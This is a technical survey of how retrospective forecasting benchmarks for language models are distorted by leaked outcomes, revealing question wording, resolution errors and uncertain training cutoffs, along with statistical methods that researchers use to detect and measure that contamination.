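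This is leakage even if the model has no memory of her death and no access to the internet, because the question's presence in the test is itself evidence of the answer. To use that evidence, the model has to know or guess roughly when the test is taking place and that the evaluator selected resolved questions. A prompt that gives only the forecast date makes the deduction harder, but a model might still learn the pattern if its developer trained it on older question sets built the same way.

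Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched published datasets for questions whose early resolution gave away the answer. Danny Halawi and colleagues had collected questions that resolved by January 2024, and at least 3.8% of them had this problem. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The share was at least 10% in a dataset from Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, whose questions had resolved by August 2024.

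Even at 3.8% of the dataset, these questions can affect a model's score. Suppose an honest forecast for each of them would be 20% and all of them resolve yes. The honest forecaster scores 0.64 on each, while a model that deduces the answer scores 0. Averaged over the whole dataset, the difference is 0.024, which is as large as the smallest improvement over the base rate that *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* found for a Claude model on questions after the cutoff. Nobody has shown that models exploit these questions, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues don't claim that they do, but an evaluator cannot tell from the score alone whether a model has done so.

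They propose including a question only if every possible resolution could be checked on the scoring date. The question about the Queen fails this test in 2025 because nobody could yet have confirmed a yes, and the Sudan question fails it until 2036. The rule also removes the selection bias that Lehmann describes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues followed it in their consistency study by using only platform questions that were due to resolve, and did resolve, within the study's period.

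To apply the rule, an evaluator needs each question's original deadline, not just the date it resolved. If a dataset records only the resolution date, the evaluator has to go back to the platform for the deadlines.

### Questions written from yesterday's news

Writing questions from news articles after the event creates a similar problem, even when every deadline has passed. Newspapers report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but not that schools in Washington are staying open. A question writer who works from such articles will therefore mostly ask about things that happened.

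To balance the answers, Dai and colleagues instructed the model to write one question with the answer yes and one with the answer no for each article. The wording can still reveal the answer. One question asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. The answer is yes, and nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. A question with the answer no can be just as revealing, such as one that asks whether the prosecution's key witness in a New York trial will be someone other than Michael Cohen. That is an odd thing to ask unless the witness was Cohen.

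Paleka, Goel and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they call this judgement subjective. For a more objective test, they trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to predict the answers from the wording of earlier questions alone, then tested it on later ones. The model had no news articles and was too old to know the outcomes. They report in the main text that weak classifiers of this kind exceeded 80% accuracy on Dai and colleagues' yes-or-no questions. In the appendix, they instead report up to 80% on the four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%. The same approach reached only 55% on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, both balanced so that guessing would get 50%.

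The two descriptions differ slightly, but under either one the wording reveals much of the answer. A small model from 2021 probably wasn't forecasting events in 2024 from a single sentence about each.

Dai and colleagues filtered their questions with a language model that scored each one on seven criteria, including whether it leaked information. Human annotators agreed with 85% of the model's decisions to keep or reject a question. Scoring questions one at a time probably can't catch the problem, because a question can look reasonable on its own and still share with thousands of others a pattern that gives away the answer. Training a weak classifier on the whole set is a better check and takes little compute.

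The result is nearly impossible to interpret as a measure of calibration. A sensible forecaster would give the Detroit event a probability far below 1%, and on a set full of such questions would look badly overconfident that nothing will happen. A model that recognizes the style of question could answer 90% and look well calibrated. Neither result is evidence about how the models would do on questions that people ask in advance.

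Some methods partly correct the lean towards yes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues had a model change the main details of each question, for example turning one about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in the United States. They generated 4,763 variants from 221 questions, then used an online search tool to find the answers. They discarded 2,095 questions for which the tool could not settle the answer or contradicted the original one. Proof that something did not happen is harder to find, so this step may have brought back some of the lean towards yes. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses short-answer questions instead. That removes the yes-or-no cue, but the subject of each question still comes from something that made the news.

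It is better to write the questions before the outcomes exist, as Bosse and colleagues did. In their set, 29% of the answers are yes, close to the 30% on Metaculus. FutureSearch, the company where they work, has since released 1,417 questions written in advance, along with web pages saved at the time, so that evaluators can use them retrospectively. Sets like this are still skewed. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a question asks whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer is almost always no. A model could do well on these questions by assuming that institutions are slow, a pattern that human forecasters might also have learned.

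### When the recorded answer is wrong

The people who resolve questions sometimes get the outcome wrong. Polymarket has repeatedly settled markets incorrectly or in ways that were disputed, even though money depends on the answer. Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions. Official data are more reliable, but agencies revise their figures. ForecastBench scores against the latest version, so an answer can change when the figure is close to a threshold.

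Researchers usually use language models with web access to find the answers to large question sets. Paleka, Goel and colleagues put the error rate of one such method at 1 to 5%. Bosse and colleagues used three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 deciding when they disagreed, and paid an expert to check 100 of the answers by hand. The expert found one "yes" that should have been "no", one "no" that should have been "yes", and two questions that the software should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9% from these four errors, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. If only the two reversed answers count, the same calculation gives about 3%.

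Most of these mistakes would hardly affect a model's average score, but they matter a great deal for very confident forecasts. If an event has true probability $p$ and the resolver reverses a share $e$ of all answers at random, the observed frequency of yes is

$$p(1-e)+(1-p)e = p+e(1-2p)$$

With $e$ at 3%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see the following:

| Correct forecast | Observed frequency of yes |
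|---:|---:|
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 21.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 87.6% |
| 99% | 96.1% |

If a share $e$ of the answers is recorded the wrong way round, forecasts near 50% are barely affected, but those near 0% and 100% look overconfident. When $e$ is 3%, events given a 1% chance seem to happen about four times as often as they should. An evaluator who knew $e$ could correct for this by subtracting $e$ from the observed frequency and dividing by $1-2e$, but in practice $e$ has to be estimated. If an evaluator checks 100 answers and finds two reversed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%, so events correctly given a 1% chance could be recorded as happening between 1.6% and 7.9% of the time. A check of that size is too small to show whether a model's 1% forecasts are right or several times too low.

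Wrong answers also change which forecasts earn the best score. If 3% of answers are wrong, a forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance would score better on average by forecasting 3.9%. The gain is less than 0.001 on the Brier score but about 0.025 on the log score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues work out a simple case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For an error rate $e$, the best cautious strategy for the log score is then to keep every forecast at least $2e/(1+2e)$ away from 0 and 1. When $e$ is 3%, this keeps forecasts between 5.7% and 94.3%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues chose the Brier score for their study because of such errors.

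Errors in resolving questions are unlikely to be random. Bosse and colleagues found that software struggles to confirm that an obscure event did not happen, and can also miss one that did. One of their questions was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organizations linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list. Gemini's agents got this wrong because finding the answer required searching the Treasury's database, and an absence of news reports proved little. If a resolver misses 6% of the events that happen and never invents any, events correctly forecast at 99% will be recorded as happening only 93% of the time, while 1% forecasts will still look well calibrated. An evaluator could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model is overconfident only when it predicts change.

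The best protection against resolution errors is to check some answers by hand, concentrating on the most confident forecasts. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, so 100 questions would take about 22 hours. The evaluator should check a random sample of all forecasts below 5% or above 95%, including those that seem to have been right. Checking only the ones that seem to have failed would correct the errors that made the model look worse and leave the ones that made it look better.

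## Checking where the model's knowledge ends

A retrospective test fails if the model learned the answers in training. Most evaluators guard against this by comparing each question's dates with the model's stated cutoff. But as Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out, developers publish that date to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing about those events.

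### What a stated cutoff leaves out

The stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Data used for later tuning, such as people's ratings of answers, can mention newer events. A few developers, including Mistral, give no cutoff date.

A developer may also publish two different dates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a page of specifications, defines a "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5 this is February 2025, but Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the model's training data. An evaluator who used the first date would count five months of possibly familiar events as unseen. Research papers can also list the wrong date. Nel gives April 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, while Anthropic's help page gives August.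 This error did no harm because all of Nel's questions closed in October or later.

News can also reach a model through its system prompt, the instructions that software places before the user's question. Paleka, Goel and colleagues cite a leaked prompt for Anthropic's chat application that included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

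The researchers also tried to show that a model itself had information about events after its cutoff. They used the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that the two leaders had met in San Francisco on 15 November. The two governments had not announced the meeting until 8 November. But the researchers say they cannot confirm that this was leakage. Newspapers had already been discussing a November visit in October, and the answer could have been a guess at the most likely day.

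### Estimating the effective cutoff

For models that reveal their token probabilities, an evaluator can look for the period whose text the model predicts best. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\ldots,x_N$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the training data usually has a lower perplexity.

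In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to successive versions of the same documents. They took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5%, and averaged the rest by month. The model best matches the version of Wikipedia from the month with the lowest average.

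The method worked well on Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, three open model families trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Their perplexity was lowest around March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. But for RedPajama, whose training data include a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, it was lowest in mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues found two causes in the training data. First, much of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and even its recent releases contain many old pages. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data was from before 2023. Second, the software used to remove duplicates misses copies with trivial differences, such as spacing or citation numbers, so old versions of an article can appear many times, while the recent copy of Wikipedia usually appears only once. The developers of one Falcon model had excluded Wikipedia's own site,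 but copies on other sites still gave that model a clear low point around January 2020.

The month of lowest perplexity, which Cheng and colleagues call the "effective cutoff", shows where a model's knowledge is concentrated, not where it ends. An evaluator who used it to choose forecasting questions for RedPajama would treat more than three years of events in the training data as unknown to the model. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with the documented cutoffs of 13 base models and found an average error of 2.71 years. The paper's own test finds the first year for which a model gives "is" or "will" a higher probability than "was" after a phrase such as "In 2022 there". Its average error was 0.85 years, which is still too large for choosing questions month by month.

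Asking about news from known dates is more direct, and it works on commercial models that return only text. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713 with answers that were hard to predict, such as the date of an actor's death. The same language model graded each tested model's answers from 0 to 2, and the researchers used an algorithm to search for dates when the average grade dropped sharply.

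| Model | Stated cutoff | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |

When a model's average grade drops twice, the evaluator needs the later drop. Claude Sonnet 4's average grade fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then, 22 months later, to 0.05. The model still had considerable knowledge of the months in between. Asking a model for its cutoff is a poor substitute for measuring it. Grok-4's answer was a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b's was September 2021.

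A drop can also reflect a refusal to answer. GPT-4o declined 99% of the questions about events after October 2023. This fits its stated cutoff but doesn't settle the question about Biden and Xi, because the model might answer some of those questions under a different system prompt. A model may also fail to recall an event covered in its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which tests models trained only on historical text, therefore concludes that a recall test cannot rule out leakage.

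News questions can therefore show that a model's knowledge extends past its stated cutoff, but not that it ends earlier. For Llama 3.3, the safe cutoff to use is still December 2023, even though its grades fell in October. Training data covers recent events thinly because people have had less time to write about them, so a model may have learned a few major outcomes from the last months before its cutoff and little else. Forecasting questions are often about those major outcomes.

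### From an estimate to a safe date

An evaluator should start with the latest date the developer gives for any training data. They should then ask the model about surprising events in each month from shortly before that date until the model's release, using both a plain prompt and one that states a later cutoff. If the model answers correctly about a later event, the evaluator should move the cutoff to that event's date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues suggest then adding a buffer of a few months.

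The release date is a safe upper bound on where a model's knowledge ends if the developer leaves the weights (the numbers fixed by training) unchanged under the same version name, because those weights cannot contain later news. Most developers leave them unchanged, according to Paleka, Goel and colleagues, but Pęzik and colleagues consider release dates less reliable for models that users can reach only through the developer's servers. The evaluator should also control the system prompt, since a developer can add news to it at any time.

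The release date is now often close enough to the training cutoff to use instead of a buffer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives a training cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June. A three-month buffer from the end of January would end on 30 April, so waiting for the release date would exclude another 40 days of questions. Fable 5.1 has a cutoff in June 2026 and was released on 1 September, so a three-month buffer would end after the release and serve no purpose.

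Recent studies have used quite different buffers, and they don't all apply them to the same date.

| Study | Date compared with the cutoff | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| *When Do Language Models Add Value?* | Forecast date | At least 31 days after the model's own cutoff |
| *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* | Resolution date | Six months excluded, with one boundary for all models |
| Nel | Closing date | None after the latest cutoff among the tested models |

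The forecast date is the best one to compare with the training cutoff, because a question that resolves a week after the cutoff may have been nearly settled a month earlier, and the model could have read about it. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* is strict on this point, though its buffer is short, and it states that it cannot prove the training data contained no information about the outcomes.

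The six-month buffer in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* does not ensure that its test markets resolved after every model's training cutoff. The paper excludes markets that resolved in the first half of 2025 and treats all later ones as unseen. It based this boundary on the earliest cutoff among its Claude models, but a shared set of questions has to come after the latest. The paper lists a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would place 480 of that model's roughly 1,150 "post-cutoff" markets before the cutoff. Anthropic's help page gives August 2025, which would reduce that number to about 50 at most. When the paper varied the buffer from 0 to 360 days for the Opus models, their Brier score on later markets stayed between 0.180 and 0.195, so the buffer's length seems to have mattered little for these markets. Other evaluators could easily repeat this check on their own markets.

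Nel's rule correctly starts from the latest cutoff among the five models, which he sets at 1 October 2025. This leaves a generous buffer for models with older training data but none for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoffs he lists only as "October 2025". His questions closed over 46 days in October and November, so if those two models' training data ran to the end of October, it could include the answers to some of them.

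### Telling a model to forget

Every buffer reduces the supply of questions, so it would help if a model could ignore what it knows. Li and colleagues tested whether models can do this, using their Metaculus questions. About 200 of these had resolved before April 2024, the earliest cutoff among their nine models, and about 275 had resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff. Two of the four prompts asked for a probability directly, and the other two asked for step-by-step reasoning first. One prompt of each kind also told the model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Each model answered each question three times per prompt.

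If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on both groups of questions, as people did. The models' average Brier scores were far apart, at 0.11 and 0.24. However, the 0.11 appears to come from prompts without the instruction, although one of the paper's tables labels it otherwise. Adding the instruction closed 48% of the gap. This table shows the remaining gap.

| Prompt, with the instruction to forget | Six ordinary models | Three reasoning models |
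|---|---:|---:|
| Direct answer | 0.064 | 0.086 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.067 | 0.097 |

(The paper's opening figure gives a score of 0.13 with the instruction, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers and would mean that it helped much less.)

Without an instruction to forget, step-by-step reasoning made the models worse on the earlier questions and better on the later ones. With the instruction, reasoning changed little and, if anything, widened the gap. The gap was also larger for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers trained them to reason at length. Li and colleagues suspect that this training teaches models to build a plausible argument for an answer they have already learned. A simpler possibility is that these models have memorised more outcomes.

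Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the problem. An automated check, which agreed with human reviewers on 94% of a small sample, found no reference to later events in more than 98% of the written reasoning. The instruction worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Elections and wars receive far more coverage, which probably makes their outcomes harder for the models to set aside.

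The paper tracks two models by quarter, and each got worse after its own cutoff. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 after September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's rose by about 0.17 after January 2025. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, between the two cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model to have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. Harder questions alone probably don't explain these rises, because they should have affected both models at the same time.

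In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that telling a model to forget everything after a given date changed its answer about 82.5% of the time when the question asked directly about a later fact, but only 19.2% of the time when the later fact merely influenced the answer. For example, a model told to pretend its cutoff is 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them. Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions, with success rates of 48% to 72%. Forecasting questions often depend on later events in the same indirect way, but removing every trace of an outcome from a probability is harder than changing an answer between two options.

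Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the prompt by having the model first restate its pretended cutoff in one sentence and then recall relevant facts from before that date, with their years. On a filtered set of the same indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25.1%. They also asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 historical events had ever happened, with pretended cutoffs up to nine years before each event. The improved prompt raised the success rate from 72% to 89.5%.

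Asai and colleagues did not test whether their prompt makes forecasts on old questions as uncertain as forecasts on new ones. An evaluator would need questions from after the model's real cutoff to check this, and could use those questions to test calibration directly.

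## Measuring how much leaked outcomes distort the scores

Buffers and recall tests reduce the risk that a model has read the answers, but they don't measure how much reading some of them improves its score. Evaluators usually estimate this by comparing scores on questions that resolved before and after the cutoff, and attributing any advantage on the earlier ones to memory. Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this comparison cannot measure leakage, and propose two methods that can.

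### Why comparing before and after fails

Models legitimately have more information about times near their cutoff, because training text covers recent years more densely than earlier ones and goes out of date after the cutoff. The training text of a model with a December 2025 cutoff may include polls for a January 2026 election, but it will contain much less about an election in November 2026. Zhang and Stadie call this effect recency. Because the cutoff affects both recency and leakage, either can cause a gap between earlier and later scores.

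To show that the problem is real, they tested five leading models on market questions from ForecastBench that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. If those dates are right, no model could have memorised an answer. They subtracted each model's Brier score from the crowd's to allow for difficulty, and split each model's questions at the median resolution date. Relative to the crowd, GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 all did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the usual check would have wrongly concluded that all four had remembered answers.

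The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, but its questions also covered the shortest period. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, March to July 2026, every gap was between 0.001 and 0.017. These small gaps fit recency, because knowledge has little time to go stale within a few months. They would also fit a change in the questions, if the older ones were easier for models relative to the crowd, and the check fails under either explanation.

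The proof needs only a little notation. Let $g$ be a question's resolution date minus the model's cutoff, so that $g<0$ means the answer could have leaked. Let $m(g)$ be the model's measured average Brier score, $m_0(g)$ the honest score it would have had without leaked outcomes, and $L(g)$ the improvement from leakage. Then

$$m(g)=m_0(g)-L(g),\qquad L(g)\ge 0,\qquad L(g)=0\ \text{ for } g\ge 0$$

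An evaluator observes only $m$. Before the cutoff, any honest score between $m$ and 1 fits the data equally well, because a larger $L$ can always make up the difference. The average inflation $B$ could therefore be anywhere in the range

$$0\le B\le 1-\mathbb{E}[m(g)\mid g<0]$$

If a model scores 0.15 on the earlier questions, leakage could have improved its score by anywhere from 0 to 0.85. More questions would make the 0.15 more precise but wouldn't narrow that range. Even assuming that the model without leakage would do no worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25, leakage could still have improved the score by up to 0.10. That is more than most differences between models in this field.

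The theorem also means that similar scores on both sides of the cutoff don't show that a test is free of leakage. For example, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* takes the Claude models' similar scores to mean that the cutoff had almost no overall effect, but if the older markets were harder, leakage could have hidden part of the difference in difficulty. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) show in *Test of Time* that the wording of questions matters too. Fill-in-the-blank questions and questions rewritten by a language model gave very different patterns over time, even when both came from the same documents. Rewriting the problems in a coding benchmark also removed a clear drop in scores after the cutoff.

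The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested 15 models on questions from Manifold. The advantage of large commercial models over small local ones fell from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, which Douven attributes to contamination. Contamination probably explains part of the fall, but the commercial models mostly had later cutoffs, so they could also have read more legitimate background on the older questions.

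### How a partial memory improves a score

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage moves the honest forecast $h$ part of the way towards the outcome $y$:

$$p=(1-w)h+wy$$

The weight $w$ is 0 if nothing leaked and 1 if the model is certain of the answer. Subtracting $y$ from both sides gives $p-y=(1-w)(h-y)$, and squaring gives

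$$(p-y)^2=(1-w)^2(h-y)^2$$

The Brier score therefore falls by the share $1-(1-w)^2=w(2-w)$.

| Weight on the outcome, $w$ | Share of the honest Brier score removed |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% |

Moving halfway to the answer gives three quarters of the benefit of full memorisation, because squaring penalises large errors most and those shrink first.

The benefit of a leak also depends on how wrong the honest forecast would have been. If a model would honestly give 90% to an event that happens, even perfect memory of the outcome lowers the score by only 0.01. If it would have given 10%, a weight of 0.5 on the remembered outcome lowers the score by 0.61. We therefore learn little about the damage to the score from knowing that, say, 5% of questions leaked. The formula assumes that leaked information never misleads, so it doesn't cover false reports in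 the training text that pull a forecast away from the truth.

### What leakage does to a reliability curve

A reliability curve plots how often events happened against the probability that the model gave them. Suppose a model would honestly and correctly give 70% to each of a large group of events. With $w=0.5$, it gives 85% to those that happen and 35% to those that don't. The Brier score falls from 0.21 to

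$$0.7\times0.15^2+0.3\times0.35^2=0.0525$$

On the reliability curve, however, events forecast at 85% always happen and events forecast at 35% never do. The model looks badly underconfident, although it has only partly memorized the outcomes. The average gap between forecast and observed frequency has risen from 0 to 21 percentage points, while the Brier score has improved fourfold.

A similar distortion appears across the whole curve. Suppose the honest forecasts are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $w$ is the same for every question and below 0.5. For forecasts between $w$ and $1-w$, the formula implies an observed frequency of

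$$\frac{p-w}{1-2w}$$

| Forecast | No leakage | $w=0.1$ | $w=0.2$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | 83% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 100% |

Leakage distorts the calibration curve in exactly the opposite direction from wrongly recorded answers, which make a model look overconfident. In this simple case, a 3% rate of recording errors and a leakage weight of 0.03 would cancel, and the curve would look perfect for forecasts between 3% and 97%.

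Leakage can also hide real overconfidence. Suppose that, without leakage, a model's 90% forecasts come true 82% of the time and its 10% forecasts 18% of the time, with the other forecasts in line between them. If its forecasts are again spread evenly, giving the leaked outcome a weight of only 0.1 changes those figures to 89% and 11%. An evaluator would report that the model is well calibrated, but it would still be overconfident on new questions.

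Zhang and Stadie tried to detect leakage from apparent underconfidence by measuring the covariance between a model's forecasts and its remaining errors, $y-p$. Under their assumptions, this equals $w(1-w)$ times the average of $h(1-h)$. It is positive for a partial memory but zero for a perfect one, which leaves no errors to measure. Real models are also overconfident, which lowers the covariance and can hide leakage. For Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, the best simple correction on 168 uncertain questions divided the log-odds of every forecast by about 8, which turns 99% into 64%. Without such a correction, the covariance was negative even where the researchers had planted leaked answers. On ordinary forecasting questions, the result changed with the method of correction, so they recommend the test only for detecting leakage, not measuring it.

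### Two ways to isolate leakage

One repair looks for a sudden change at the cutoff, a method that economists call regression discontinuity. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. If scores suddenly get worse there, the size of the jump measures the leakage just before that date:

$$J=m(0^+)-m(0^-)=L(0^-)$$

$0^-$ and $0^+$ mean just before and just after the cutoff. The method assumes that the score would not jump at the cutoff without leakage, which might be false if the mix of questions changed that week. It also requires the correct cutoff date. The jump can understate the effect of leakage, because the training data contain little text about the last few weeks before the cutoff and because some outcomes just after it were already nearly settled by then. A small jump therefore does not rule out greater leakage on older questions.

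The alternative, called difference-in-differences, compares the tested model with a clean one that has not seen the outcomes. Suppose the tested model scores 0.14 on the earlier questions and 0.22 on the later ones, while the clean model scores 0.20 and 0.23. The tested model's score worsens by 0.08 and the clean model's by 0.03, so the estimated effect of leakage is 0.05. Adding this to 0.14 gives an adjusted score of 0.19.

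The clean model does not have to be as good as the tested model, but the method works only if both models' scores would change by the same amount without leakage. A much weaker clean model may gain less from recency, and the method then counts some of the tested model's gain from recency as leakage. Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this by replacing GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the clean model for Qwen3.5. The leakage estimate rose from 0.020 to 0.055, although neither figure was statistically significant.

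The same subtraction is possible with the Polymarket results in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, which treats all its markets as having resolved after the October 2023 cutoff of Qwen2.5 32B. Qwen's score improved by 0.021 between the older and newer markets, and the Claude models' scores improved by 0.010 to 0.031. Subtracting each Claude model's improvement from Qwen's gives leakage estimates from −0.010 to 0.011, which support the paper's conclusion better than the similar scores do. The estimates are rough because Qwen was the weaker forecaster and because the market records go back to 2021, so its training data may have included some of the earliest outcomes.

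Both methods correct an average score but not the individual forecasts. They cannot restore a reliability curve, because that would require knowing how far leakage moved each forecast. An evaluator who finds leakage should redraw the curve using only questions about events after the cutoff.

### Testing the methods on planted answers

Zhang and Stadie checked their methods on a pair of models for which they knew what had leaked. They further trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 base model on about 95 million tokens of Wikipedia text, mixed with invented news-style documents about ForecastBench questions. One model's documents stated the real outcomes, and the other model received the same documents with the outcomes removed. For each of 988 questions, the researchers randomly chose whether to include 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of the document.

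The copy with the answers gained about 0.01 on the Brier score from one document, about 0.04 from sixteen and 0.063 from sixty-four. On questions with no documents, the difference was −0.003, consistent with zero. The fitted weight $w$ rose from 0.24 with one document to 0.42 with sixty-four. Hubble, a separate set of models whose developers planted benchmark answers during pretraining, showed a similar rise. Sixteen copies of an answer raised accuracy on its question-answering tests by about 21 percentage points.

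The $w(2-w)$ formula predicted the gains fairly well when Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions into five groups by the clean copy's actual error. Its predictions fell within the margin of error in seven of ten comparisons, but overstated the gain on the hardest questions. At sixty-four documents, the measured gain rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. Sorting by actual error partly builds in this rise, because a forecast that was already right has little room to improve. When they sorted by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand, the gain at sixty-four documents was no larger in the most uncertain third (0.053) than in the others (0.068 each). At sixteen documents, that third showed no gain, although the formula predicted 0.125. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating how a partial memory affects a score than for predicting which questions leakage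 will affect most.

The jump test measured a change of 0.052 at the pretend cutoff in the copy with the answers and 0.012 in the clean copy. But the average gain on the planted questions was 0.024, so the jump was about twice the inflation an evaluator would want to remove.

Much of the excess seems to come from the model learning to lean towards "no" in general, as 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". On later questions, about which it had received no documents, its average probability of "yes" was almost 10 percentage points lower than the clean copy's. This lean did little harm on questions from before the cutoff, where few answers were "yes", but it worsened the scores on later questions by 0.028. Leaked outcomes can therefore bias forecasts of events that the model has never read about. Zhang and Stadie think the effect is probably smaller in ordinary training, where the leaked text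 is more varied.

### Results for commercial and open models

Zhang and Stadie compared four recent models with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found no significant jump at the four models' own cutoffs. The estimates were −0.051 for GPT-5.4, −0.009 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.022 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.034 for GPT-5.5. In a separate test with GPT-5 as the clean model, none of five models had a significantly positive estimate, although all five had scored better on the earlier questions before the adjustment.

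These results are weak evidence that the models are uncontaminated. The smallest jump the first test could reliably detect ranged from 0.053 to 0.111, depending on the model, so it would often have missed one as large as the 0.052 in the deliberately contaminated copy. In the separate test, the smallest detectable jump ranged from 0.046 to 0.098. The developer of Qwen3.5, the main target of that test, gives only a year for the cutoff, and leakage spread evenly across the training period would not have shown up.

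Zhang and Stadie also had a better comparison for GPT-5.5, the live forecasts in ForecastBench's archive. They compared its answers to old questions with archived forecasts from GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, and found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). When they limited the archived forecasts to similar horizons, the estimate rose to 0.108.

The finding rests on only 60 questions before the cutoff and 339 after it. It also assumes that the documented cutoff is accurate to within about a month and that nothing else changed the difference between GPT-5.5 and the archive at that time. At dates with no cutoff, the researchers found jumps of up to 0.048 in either direction, which are smaller than the 0.078 jump at the cutoff but large enough to suggest caution. They also moved the assumed cutoff 60 days earlier. A single break in December should have produced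 a jump of 0.042 in that test, but they measured −0.017, though with only 18 questions before the earlier date.

The two estimates for GPT-5.5, 0.034 and 0.078, do not necessarily conflict. MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 have cutoffs in January 2026, so they may have memorised the same outcomes, which would hide leakage in GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 probably had some help from leaked outcomes, though Zhang and Stadie say their result is not an accusation. Adding 0.078 to its score would not be a valid correction, because the jump in the planted test was twice the average inflation.

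In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) found that models' memory of outcomes was easier to detect than its effect on forecasts. They gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth that quarter had been above 2%. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a strong quarter than to a weak one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. A model trained only on text up to 2011 reached 60% on quarters from 2012 to 2024, apparently from general expectations about dates and periods, so guessing is the wrong baseline for a memory test. Six of seven modern models did significantly better than models that could not have known the answers. Yet when the researchers used the modern models to help forecast growth, any advantage from memory was a few percent of the error, less than the difference of about 9% to 13% that their data could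 reliably detect.

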